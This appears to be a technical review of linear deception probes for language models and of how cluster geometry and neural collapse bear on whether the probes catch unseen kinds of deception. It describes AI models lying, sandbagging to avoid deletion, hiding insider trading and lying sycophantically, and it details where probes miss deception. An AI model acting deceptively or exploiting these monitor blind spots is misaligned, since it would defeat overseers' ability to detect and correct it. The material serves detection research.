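# Representation Geometry and Whether Deception Probes Generalize to Unseen Kinds of Deception

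## How deception probes work and what an unseen kind of deception is

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large language model and scores how likely it is that the model is deceiving someone. Researchers build these probes because a well-told lie can read like an honest answer, but the computation behind the two may differ. Checking for that difference with a probe takes little compute. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) puts it at one dot product per response, with no extra run of the model.

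The main doubt about probes is whether they generalize. Developers can train a probe only on deception they already know how to produce, such as a model lying about simple facts on request, but they most want to catch kinds of deception that nobody has examples of yet.

### From a response to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the Meta model used in much of this research, an activation has 8,192 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

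To train a probe, researchers need responses that they can label honest or deceptive. A common way to get them is to use instruction pairs, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) do in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They take a plain fact, such as one about the blue whale, and feed it to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the reply is word for word the same, only the instruction can make the activations differ. They also drop the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe cannot simply detect whether the finished statement is true. The remaining difference should reflect the intention to deceive. Across 2,000 probes they trained, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer accounted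 for 2.7%.

The researchers then record the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the stack, and average them over the response tokens. This gives one vector $z$ per response. Logistic regression looks for a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that make

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot z + b)}}$$

fit the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorizing. The difference of means is cruder. It takes the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one and scores a response by how far it lies along that line:

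$$d = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}, \qquad s(z) = \frac{z \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

Both methods take a dot product with a single direction, so the result is called a linear probe. They can produce quite different directions from the same data, because logistic regression accounts for how the two classes overlap, while the difference of means uses only their centres.

To turn a probe's score into a verdict, researchers run the probe on control responses that have nothing to do with deception and set a threshold that only a small share of them, typically 1%, exceed. The control responses usually come from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers.

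### Ranking well and catching little

Two numbers describe how well a probe does. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores above a randomly chosen honest one. It is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing, and below 0.5 when the probe ranks honest responses above deceptive ones. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of deceptive responses that score above a threshold set to allow, say, one false alarm per hundred honest responses. AUROC needs no threshold, so Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, prefer it to plain accuracy, which falls when the threshold is badly placed. But a good AUROC can be misleading for a monitor in actual use, which does need a threshold.

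Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest responses and 100 lies. Ten of the lies score higher than every honest response. The other 90 score higher than 950 of the honest responses but lower than the remaining 50, which are all fiction. A random lie then outscores a random honest response with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, which looks excellent. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to fall among the fiction scores, where the probe catches ten of the lies and misses the other 90.

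Smoother distributions reduce the effect but don't remove it. If honest and deceptive scores follow normal distributions of equal width, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.96 but recall at a 1% false positive rate is about 57%.

A threshold can also be wrong because it was set on different data. Al Zami and colleagues show this on Liars' Bench, a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though it has been shown to know it. A probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generally scores these lies higher than honest answers, but it flags none of them at the threshold that flags 1% of unrelated chat responses from Alpaca.

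### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two small training sets. One contained instruction pairs like those just described. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the other contained short role-play scenes in which a character stands to gain, sometimes from honesty and sometimes from misleading another person.

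They then tested the unchanged probes on richer situations. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on a confidential tip and hides this from a manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, which is known as sandbagging. The team compared several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, difference of means and one built on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). The methods performed much more similarly at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

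The AUROCs ran from 0.96 to 0.999, although the probe had been trained on little more than one-line facts. This is the best evidence that a probe can generalize to a different kind of deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance promising for monitoring but insufficient as a robust defence. Their probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

The ranking result has held up better than the recall figure. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) replicated the probe by training a logistic regression on instruction pairs at layer 22 and setting the threshold on 1,000 Alpaca responses. On the role-play test, it reached an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7% at 1% false positives. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rechecked the original study's headline recall of 96% or more. They found a discrepancy in the released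 code that calibrates the threshold, and correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. The probe is still useful at that level, but it misses about one lie in four on data where its AUROC is high.

### Lying, being wrong, and misleading with the truth

Al Zami and colleagues, following Liars' Bench, count a statement as a lie only when the model asserts something it believes to be false. They take its belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A model that invents a fact and has no contrary belief is therefore wrong but not lying. Sometimes the wording doesn't show whether a statement is a lie. In the hazardous-question data from Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest denials consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

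Strategic deception is a narrower idea. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Saying a known falsehood without that aim does not qualify. This makes role-play hard to classify, since a model playing a liar may merely be following instructions within a fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues instead count a statement as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They do so for safety reasons, because a user who reads the falsehood is misled either way. Neither convention is obviously right, but they put different labels on the same transcript, which changes a probe's measured performance. In practice, roughly a quarter of the labels changed when Hopkins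 and colleagues had a second model re-examine their candidate lies with full information.

Deception also does not require a falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses an example from the American perjury case *Bronston v. United States*. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. His answer was true, but it gave the examiner the false impression that Bronston had never had a personal account.

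Berger tested whether models can do the same and whether probes notice. He gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 97 questions, each with an honest, a false and a misleading but not false reply to choose from. Told to deceive without lying, and shown two examples, Gemma picked the misleading reply 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral managed only 22, no better than chance. Berger then trained probes on about 6,200 true and false statements and applied them to the replies:

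| Model | Lies flagged | Misleading replies flagged | Honest replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84% | 47% | 18% |

On all three models, the probes score misleading replies between lies and honest answers, so they detect them to some extent, but far less than outright lies. When Berger trained the probes on statements placed inside a short dialogue, detection of misleading replies rose by 17 to 26 percentage points and false alarms fell. These results support only limited conclusions about the Apollo-style probe. Berger trained his probes to detect falsity, whereas instruction pairs are meant to capture intent, and his models chose from ready-made replies on request, which may be more reflexive than planned.

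### Kinds of deception, and when one is unseen

The research on generalization draws on a fairly small stock of behaviours.

| Kind | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played lying | A model cast as a drug company's press officer blames a recall on packaging when the suspected cause is contamination | Hopkins and colleagues |
| Concealed insider trading | A model cast as a trader hides from its manager that it used a confidential tip | Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues |
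| Sandbagging | A chess model faces deletion if its rating climbs too high, and passes over a mate in two | Hopkins and colleagues |
| Sycophantic lying | A model drops an answer it gave under neutral questioning because the user holds the opposite view | Hopkins and colleagues |
| Unfaithful explanation | A model picks a wrong answer because a star marks it, then gives scientific reasons that never mention the star | Hopkins and colleagues |
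| Denying knowledge | A model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question that it can in fact answer | Al Zami and colleagues |
| Trained concealment | A fine-tuned model uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, then denies having any idea of the user's gender | Cooney and colleagues |
| Misleading with the truth | Asked what hippos eat, a model remarks that most African predators hunt antelope and zebras | Berger |

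Whether any of these kinds of deception is unseen depends on the probe's training data. Sycophancy, for example, is unseen for a probe trained on instruction pairs. The test data (the target) can differ from the training data (the source) in several ways. The mildest difference is a new topic, such as lies about chemistry when the source contains lies about cities. A new format is a larger change, such as moving from single sentences to long conversations. The motive can also change, from obeying an instruction to avoiding deletion or pleasing a user.

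The deepest change is in mechanism, meaning how the model arrives at the deceptive output. Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The model is probably producing a learned response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything, and they see no prior reason to expect this to resemble a calculated bluff much internally. A change in mechanism is also the hardest to verify, because the transcript may look the same in either case.

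In practice, these differences occur together. The chess example differs from a sentence about whales in topic, format, motive and quite possibly mechanism, so if a probe fails on it, it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

### Reusing a probe, refitting it, and noticing something new

Researchers use "generalize" for several different experiments. In the frozen-probe test, they train a probe on the source and apply it unchanged to the target. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran this test, which matches the situation of a developer facing a kind of deception for which no labelled examples exist.

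To refit a probe, researchers keep the model and its activations but train a new direction on labelled examples from the target. If the refitted probe succeeds, the activations contain something that separates the target's honest and deceptive responses, but this doesn't show whether the old probe would have found it. Frozen and refitted probes can perform very differently. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues' frozen baseline instruction-pair probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

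Novelty detection is a less demanding task than detecting unseen kinds of deception. A novelty detector measures how far an activation lies from the training data and flags distant activations as unfamiliar, whether or not they are deceptive. It might therefore flag honest text in an unfamiliar form, such as a sonnet, as well as a new style of lie.

Researchers can use these tests to check whether a probe detects unseen deception better or worse when honest and deceptive activations form tight clusters, meaning ones that are compact relative to the distance between them. Tight clusters could help because the wide gap leaves room for error. If the model represents every kind of deception in one compact region, a new kind of lie should fall there too, and a probe whose direction is slightly off will still separate it from honest responses. Tight clusters could instead be a bad sign if they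 are tight because the training examples are all alike, or because training has removed the differences between them. A new lie may then differ from honesty along a dimension that the probe never had reason to use, and fall outside both clusters or among the honest responses.

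## What tight class clusters are and how they are measured

Tightness is the spread within clusters relative to the gap between them, so it does not depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles in size, the spread and the gap both double, and tightness stays the same. Measures of tightness are therefore ratios. Researchers use several, which can give very different results on the same data.

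### Five measures and one example

Take a set of activations $z$, each labelled with a class. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the average of the class means. The within-class variance $W$ is the average squared distance from an activation to the mean of its own class. The between-class variance $B$ is the average squared distance from a class mean to $\mu_G$. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, use the ratio

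$$\frac{W}{B} = \frac{\operatorname{avg}\,\lVert z - \mu_{c(z)} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{avg}_c\,\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert^2},$$

which is zero when every activation sits exactly on its class mean.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, compare two classes at a time. Their class-distance normalized variance is

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2},$$

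where $\mathrm{Var}_1$ and $\mathrm{Var}_2$ are the variances of the two classes around their own means. For two classes of equal size, $W/B$ is exactly $4V$.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, use angles instead of distances. The cosine distance between two activations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the class-separation index is

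$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the mean cosine distance between activations of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the mean over all pairs. Here a higher number means tighter clusters. Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an $R^2$ of 0.349 with the standard loss function and 0.845 with squared error. The accuracies were 77.0% and 77.2%, so two networks can be equally good at a task and differ enormously in how tightly they pack its classes.

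These three measures count spread in every direction equally. Two others take direction into account, using the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ and the between-class one $\Sigma_B$. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, compute $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$ for $C$ classes, where the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. This counts only the spread along directions in which the class means differ. The Fisher distance, which follows the discriminant analysis R. A. Fisher developed in 1936, is

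$$F = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^{\top}\, \Sigma_W^{-1}\, (\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

It measures the squared distance between two class means relative to the spread along the line between them, so a higher value again means tighter clusters. It is awkward to compute for a large language model because $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and researchers then have to regularize the matrix.

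A made-up example with two-dimensional activations shows how much the choice matters. The first number varies with honesty and the second depends only on the topic: +3 for whales and −3 for chemistry. The four honest responses lie at (0, 3), (2, 3), (0, −3) and (2, −3), and the four deceptive ones at (4, 3), (6, 3), (4, −3) and (6, −3). The means are (1, 0) and (5, 0), so the squared distance between them is 16. Every point is 1 away from its class mean horizontally and 3 vertically, which makes each variance 1 + 9 = 10. Hence

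$$V = \frac{10 + 10}{2 \times 16} = 0.625.$$

Now suppose the two topics lie ten times as far apart, at +30 and −30, and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Topics at ±3 | Topics at ±30 |
|---|---|---|
| $W/B$ (lower is tighter) | 2.5 | 225 |
| $V$ (lower is tighter) | 0.625 | 56.3 |
| $R^2$ (higher is tighter) | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$ (lower is tighter) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
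| Fisher distance (higher is tighter) | 16 | 16 |

The clusters have almost disappeared according to the first three measures, but the last two are unchanged because the extra spread is perpendicular to the line between the means. A report that deception clusters are "tight" or "loose" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

### Separable is weaker than tight

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other side. In the example, the vertical line at 3 does this with a margin on both sides, whether the topics lie at ±3 or ±30. Classes can therefore be linearly separable at any value of $V$.

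Conversely, tight classes are nearly separable. If two classes have equal variance, Cantelli's inequality (a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's) limits the share of either class that can fall on the wrong side of the midpoint between the means to $4V/(1+4V)$. This bound is under 4% at $V = 0.01$. At $V = 0.625$ it is 71%, which is too loose to be useful, although the true share in the example is zero.

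Classes are also easy to separate in high dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to $d + 1$ points in general position however they are labelled. A probe on the 8,192-dimensional activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could therefore fit random labels on several thousand responses perfectly. Success on held-out responses is more informative. The near-perfect scores of Natarajan and colleagues' refitted probes show that a good boundary exists in almost every dataset they tried, but not whether the classes are compact.

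### Neural collapse

The extreme case of tight clustering is called neural collapse, and it has a large literature. Papyan and colleagues named it after training 480 image classifiers of three designs on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on their training images. They described it by four properties of the last layer of activations, which the network's own classifier takes as input.

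1. The within-class variance shrinks towards zero, so that all training examples of a class end up at nearly the same point.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and to equal angles from each other, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between each pair. This is the widest arrangement possible, and its name is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean, measured from the common centre.
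4. The classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

With only two classes, honest and deceptive, the second property holds whether or not the network is trained, because two means always lie opposite each other around their midpoint, with a cosine of exactly −1. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves more generally that once the means of $C$ classes are centred and have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine must be $-1/(C-1)$, whatever the network has learned. Abrahao withdraws some of their own earlier claims for this reason. The third property is useful for probes. If each class has shrunk to a point, logistic regression and the difference of means find the same direction, because the classes differ only along the line between the two points.

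Training continues to change the network after the training error reaches zero, because the loss is still positive. Let $m$ be the margin by which a two-class network's score favours the right answer. The usual cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The error is zero once $m$ is positive for every training example, but the loss at $m = 1$ is still 0.31.

Raising the margins can lower the loss, and so can evening them out. Two examples with margins of 1 and 5 have an average loss of 0.16, while two with margins of 3 have an average loss of 0.05. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) gives the general result that replacing all the outputs for a class with their average never raises the cross-entropy loss.

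This evens out the outputs but leaves any spread that does not affect them. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages that remaining spread because producing it adds to the penalty without improving the outputs. Theorists usually study this with the unconstrained features model, which assumes that training can place each last-layer activation anywhere, regardless of the input. With a penalty on size, the best arrangement in that model is full collapse. The assumption is reasonable for a network large enough to memorize its training set, but it does not apply to examples the network has never seen.

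Even on training data, the degree of collapse varies. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original experiments the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits, the easiest task, and above 1 for ImageNet, the hardest.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

Hui and colleagues split the idea into three claims. Train collapse means that, as training continues, all training examples of a class converge to the same point. Weak test collapse means every new example also converges to one of these class points, though possibly the wrong one. Strong test collapse means each new example converges to the point of its most probable class.

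The strong form is not feasible, because the definition has to hold for training sets of any size. A network trained on only ten images would have to send every future image to its correct point, which would make it the best possible classifier, and ten images don't contain enough information for that. The weak form is possible, since a designer could force it by adding layers that replace each activation with a code for the class the network predicts. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce it, because the network would have to map a continuous range of inputs onto a handful of points.

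On five image datasets, Hui and colleagues often saw train collapse but never test collapse. They also trained one network on between 12,500 and 50,000 images. With more images, the variance on new data fell while the variance on the training data rose, at least by the time they stopped training. Tightness measured on training examples can therefore move in the opposite direction from tightness on new data, which is the measure that matters.

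Galanti and colleagues argue that collapse extends to new examples, which seems to contradict Hui and colleagues, but most of the conflict comes from their different definitions. Galanti and colleagues bound the gap between $V$ on the training sample and $V$ on the whole population, and the bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound of the same order for within-class variance. So with many examples per class, new examples should be almost as tightly packed as the training examples. Hui and colleagues hold the number of examples fixed and ask whether the variance on new data reaches zero, and they find that it doesn't.

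Both results apply only to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For a deception probe trained on lies about simple facts, that includes more lies about simple facts but not a trader hiding a tip from a manager.

### Whether language models collapse

A language model is a kind of classifier, since at each step it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. But its classes are tokens, and nobody labels the training text as honest or deceptive. Collapse in the ordinary sense would cluster all the contexts that precede the word "the", but it would not directly cause lies to cluster.

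Even for tokens, the conditions are poor. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which collapse normally appears, and next-token prediction breaks all of them:

- The classes should not outnumber the dimensions of the activation by more than one. The children's stories they trained on contain 29,233 distinct tokens, and their widest model had 1,024 dimensions.
- The classes should be equally common. Token frequencies are wildly unequal.
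- The same input should always have the same label. More than half of the training sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of those.
- Training should continue past zero error. Most language models see their data only a few times.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, the largest with 205 million parameters, and found that within-class variability fell as model size and training time increased. They did not study instruction-tuned or otherwise post-trained models, which are the ones deception researchers probe.

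Wu and Papyan's measure divides $V$ by the squared distance between the class means a second time, so doubling every activation cuts the measure to a quarter without making the clusters any tighter. They report that the class means did grow longer in wider and longer-trained models, which could account for part of the fall in their measure. Abrahao found that the same variant had produced a spurious, roughly hundredfold scaling trend in earlier work. The trend disappeared with unitless measures across 14 models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

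Abrahao instead found that activations stayed widely spread. In all but one of the 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance in activations lay among contexts that lead to the same next token. Differences between ten broad categories of token accounted for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, which has unusual geometry. The average $V$ between categories ranged from about 2.6 to 9.9, so the clusters were far looser than in the example above.

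Abrahao argues that this spread isn't unfinished collapse, because the model needs it to store context. For a category of two tokens, the paper proves a minimum for the within-category variance $D$:

$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1 - \bar q)}{R^2}\, I.$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average probability of the first token, $R$ is an upper limit on the difference between the two tokens' output weights (unrelated to the separation index), and $I$ is how much information the context carries about which of the two comes next. If the context is irrelevant, $I$ is zero and the category may collapse, but otherwise the activations have to differ for the model to use the context. In tests on 286 pairs of tokens in four models, the variance along the direction that decides between the two tokens always exceeded the minimum, typically by a factor of 21, so the bound is loose.

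Something similar probably holds for honest and deceptive responses, though the proof does not extend to them. When a model is halfway through a lie about whales, its activations have to encode the topic, the grammar of the sentence and what it has already claimed. If a lie about chemistry produced the same activations, the model could not finish both sentences.

A model can nevertheless group its activations by a property that the training signal does not mark. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs with labels such as "red circle" and "red square". The training signal treated these labels as unrelated, but early in training the activations clustered by shared colour and shape. With enough capacity and time, this structure faded and the activations were organised by label instead. Large models may follow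 a different course. In public training checkpoints, Abrahao saw category structure rise early, decline and then partly recover in most model sizes. Both results leave open that a model could form a deception cluster without being trained to, but they also suggest that the cluster's tightness depends on when training stopped.

Fine-tuning a model to classify text matches the original theory much more closely, since there are few classes and each text has one label. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that in this setting the best solution for a deep transformer with weight decay is close to full collapse, and closer the deeper the network. They name sentiment analysis and the detection of harmful content as suitable tasks, and do not expect collapse in language pretraining. For the usual transformer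 block, which has two linear layers after the attention step, the proof also requires weight decay to weaken as depth grows. In their experiments, small transformers trained for 5,000 passes over film reviews collapsed more with depth.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to stop well short of that optimum. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to flag toxic comments and, separately, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They expected collapse to explain their results, but it did not appear within the standard length of training. So even a model fine-tuned on labelled lies may not have collapsed.

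### Three sources of a tight cluster

Training is one possible cause of tight clusters in a model's honest and deceptive activations. Fine-tuning on labels that match the honest–deceptive distinction, or only correlate with it, can move the activations within each class closer together.

A uniform dataset can also lower $V$ without any change to the model. In the two-dimensional example, collecting only responses about whales removes all the vertical spread, so each variance drops from 10 to 1 and $V$ drops from 0.625 to 0.0625. Datasets of instruction pairs are prone to this because the pairs are so alike.

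The third source is the researcher's choice of what to read. Averaging over a response's tokens reduces the variance from fluctuations between one token and the next. In the earlier example, the variance was 10 and the gap was 4. If 8 of the 10 comes from such fluctuations and 2 from lasting differences between responses, averaging over 16 independent tokens reduces the variance to 2 + 8/16 = 2.5 and $V$ to 0.16. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real effect is smaller.

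How tightly classes cluster also depends on the layer measured. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different loss functions had similar activations through most of their depth and diverged only in about the last third. In a small network trained on digits, Hui and colleagues saw the last hidden layer collapse first and most, and Zhao and colleagues generally found label-driven geometry strongest near the output. Deception probes often use activations from layers near the middle, where the theory of collapse predicts least.

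To tell the sources of tightness apart, researchers have to vary one at a time. They can compare two differently trained models on the same responses and layer, or keep the model and layer fixed and use more varied responses. The source affects whether the tightness carries over to unseen deception. Researchers can average over the tokens of a new kind of lie as easily as over those of an old one, so at least that noise reduction carries over. Tightness that comes from a single-topic dataset is lost when the topics vary again, as when adding the chemistry responses back returns $V$ to 0.625.

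## What image-classification research found about tight clusters and transfer

Most of the evidence on tight clusters and generalization comes from image classifiers. Researchers usually train a network on one set of labelled images, freeze it, and fit a new linear classifier on its last-layer activations to recognise classes that were absent from the training set. This form of transfer learning is like refitting a probe, so it provides little evidence about how a probe would do without being refitted.

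There is a mathematical argument that tighter clusters make new classes easier to learn. This seems at first to contradict several experiments in which tighter clusters made new classes harder to learn.

### The argument that tightness helps

Galanti and colleagues wanted to explain why a network trained on one large task can often learn another from a few labelled images. They reason from the training images to new images of the same classes, then to new classes, and finally to the number of labels a new class needs.

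Take two source classes $i$ and $j$, with training images $S_i$ and $S_j$ drawn from the full populations $P_i$ and $P_j$. With high probability, the class-distance normalized variance $V$ satisfies

$$V(P_i, P_j) \le \big(V(S_i, S_j) + B\big)(1 + A)^2.$$

This is the bound on new examples mentioned earlier. $A$ and $B$ measure sampling error relative to the gap between the class means, and both typically shrink with more images per class.

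The step to new classes repeats this reasoning one level up. Galanti and colleagues treat each class as a random draw from a large population of classes, just as each image is a random draw from its class. A network that packs many randomly drawn classes tightly should then do the same for other classes from that population. In simplified form, for $l$ source classes,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[V_{\text{new}}] \le \operatorname{avg} V_{\text{source}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{l}}.$$

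The left side is the average of $V$ over random pairs of new classes. $C$ depends on the network's complexity, the largest class variance and the smallest gap between class means. It also includes a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

Few labels then suffice. Suppose a classifier averages $n$ labelled activations for each of $k$ new classes and assigns every further image to the class with the nearest average. Its expected error is at most

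$$16\,(k-1)\,V\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This limit is only twice as high with one label per class as with unlimited labels, so a small $V$ matters much more than a large $n$. For two classes with five labels each and $V = 0.01$, the limit is 19%. Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so with five labels per class the limit is informative only if $V$ is below about 0.026. The whale-and-chemistry example had a $V$ of 0.625, well above this threshold. Galanti and colleagues derive much stronger limits for activations that spread evenly in all directions or follow a normal distribution.

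They tested the argument on four image datasets. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes. For each test task, they then drew five new classes and fitted a linear classifier on a few labelled images per class. During training, $V$ fell on the training images, on new images of the same classes and on the new classes. In one setting with five labelled images per class, the simplest version of the method reached 72% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, where guessing would give 20%.

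In the same experiments, the variety of the source data predicted transfer better than the tightness of the source clusters did. Training on more classes tended to loosen the source clusters, because the task was harder, but it also tightened the clusters for new classes and improved accuracy.

### Two source classes are too few

The argument requires many source classes drawn from the same population as the target classes. A deception probe has only two classes, honest and deceptive, which is too few for the bound to be useful.

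To see why, let $\sigma^2_{\max}$ be the largest variance of any class and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between two class means. $V$ for any pair of classes can never exceed $M = \sigma^2_{\max}/\Delta^2$, whatever the training data. In the full version of the bound, one of the terms behind $C/\sqrt{l}$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{4\max\lVert z\rVert}{\Delta}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{l}}\;M,$$

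where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If two means lie at least $\Delta$ apart, some activation must have a length of at least $\Delta/2$, so the first bracket is at least 3. At 95% confidence with two source classes, the term comes to at least $7.3M$. The bound is then more than seven times looser than a limit that holds automatically. It can only drop below $M$ with 108 or more source classes, and that is before counting the term for the network's complexity.

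A developer could try to get more classes by treating each kind of deception as its own class. That would require about a hundred kinds, sampled at random from all the kinds that matter. Researchers work with perhaps a dozen, and those are far from a random sample.

Kothapalli makes a more general version of this objection, that the bound offers no guarantee when source and target classes come from different populations. Kothapalli also points out in the review that a single pair of target classes with nearly identical means can make the bound uninformative, since $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any two class means. According to Kothapalli, follow-up work in 2022 dealt with the near-identical pairs for one family of networks, but it still relied on having many source classes.

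### Tighter source classes transferred worse

Kornblith and colleagues varied cluster tightness by training networks with nine objectives. One was softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss, and the other eight change the loss or add a restraint near the output. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. For each objective, they trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. To test transfer, they fitted logistic regressions on the frozen last-layer activations for eight other datasets, including foods, car models and pet breeds.

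| Training objective | Class separation ($R^2$) | ImageNet accuracy | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 73.4% | 56.1% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalization | 0.517 | 77.8% | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Extra weight penalty | 0.572 | 77.7% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 92.4% |
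| Logit penalty | 0.601 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Softmax had the lowest accuracy on ImageNet and the loosest clusters, but its activations worked best for most other datasets. The pattern was similar in Inception v3, which has a different design.

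The nine objectives can differ in more than tightness, though. Under softmax, 92.8% of the last-layer activations were non-zero, compared with less than 25% under logit normalization, cosine softmax and squared error. Perhaps sparse activations transfer badly for some reason other than tightness.

A second experiment tests this more narrowly by changing only the temperature within a single objective, cosine softmax. This objective scores an activation against each class by the cosine of the angle between them, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in cosine becomes a lead of 10 in the network's output, which is nearly full certainty. At 0.08, the same lead becomes only 1.25. Raising the temperature therefore tightens the clusters, because the network has to align activations much more closely with their class to reach a low loss.

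| Temperature | Class separation ($R^2$) | ImageNet accuracy | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5% | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% |

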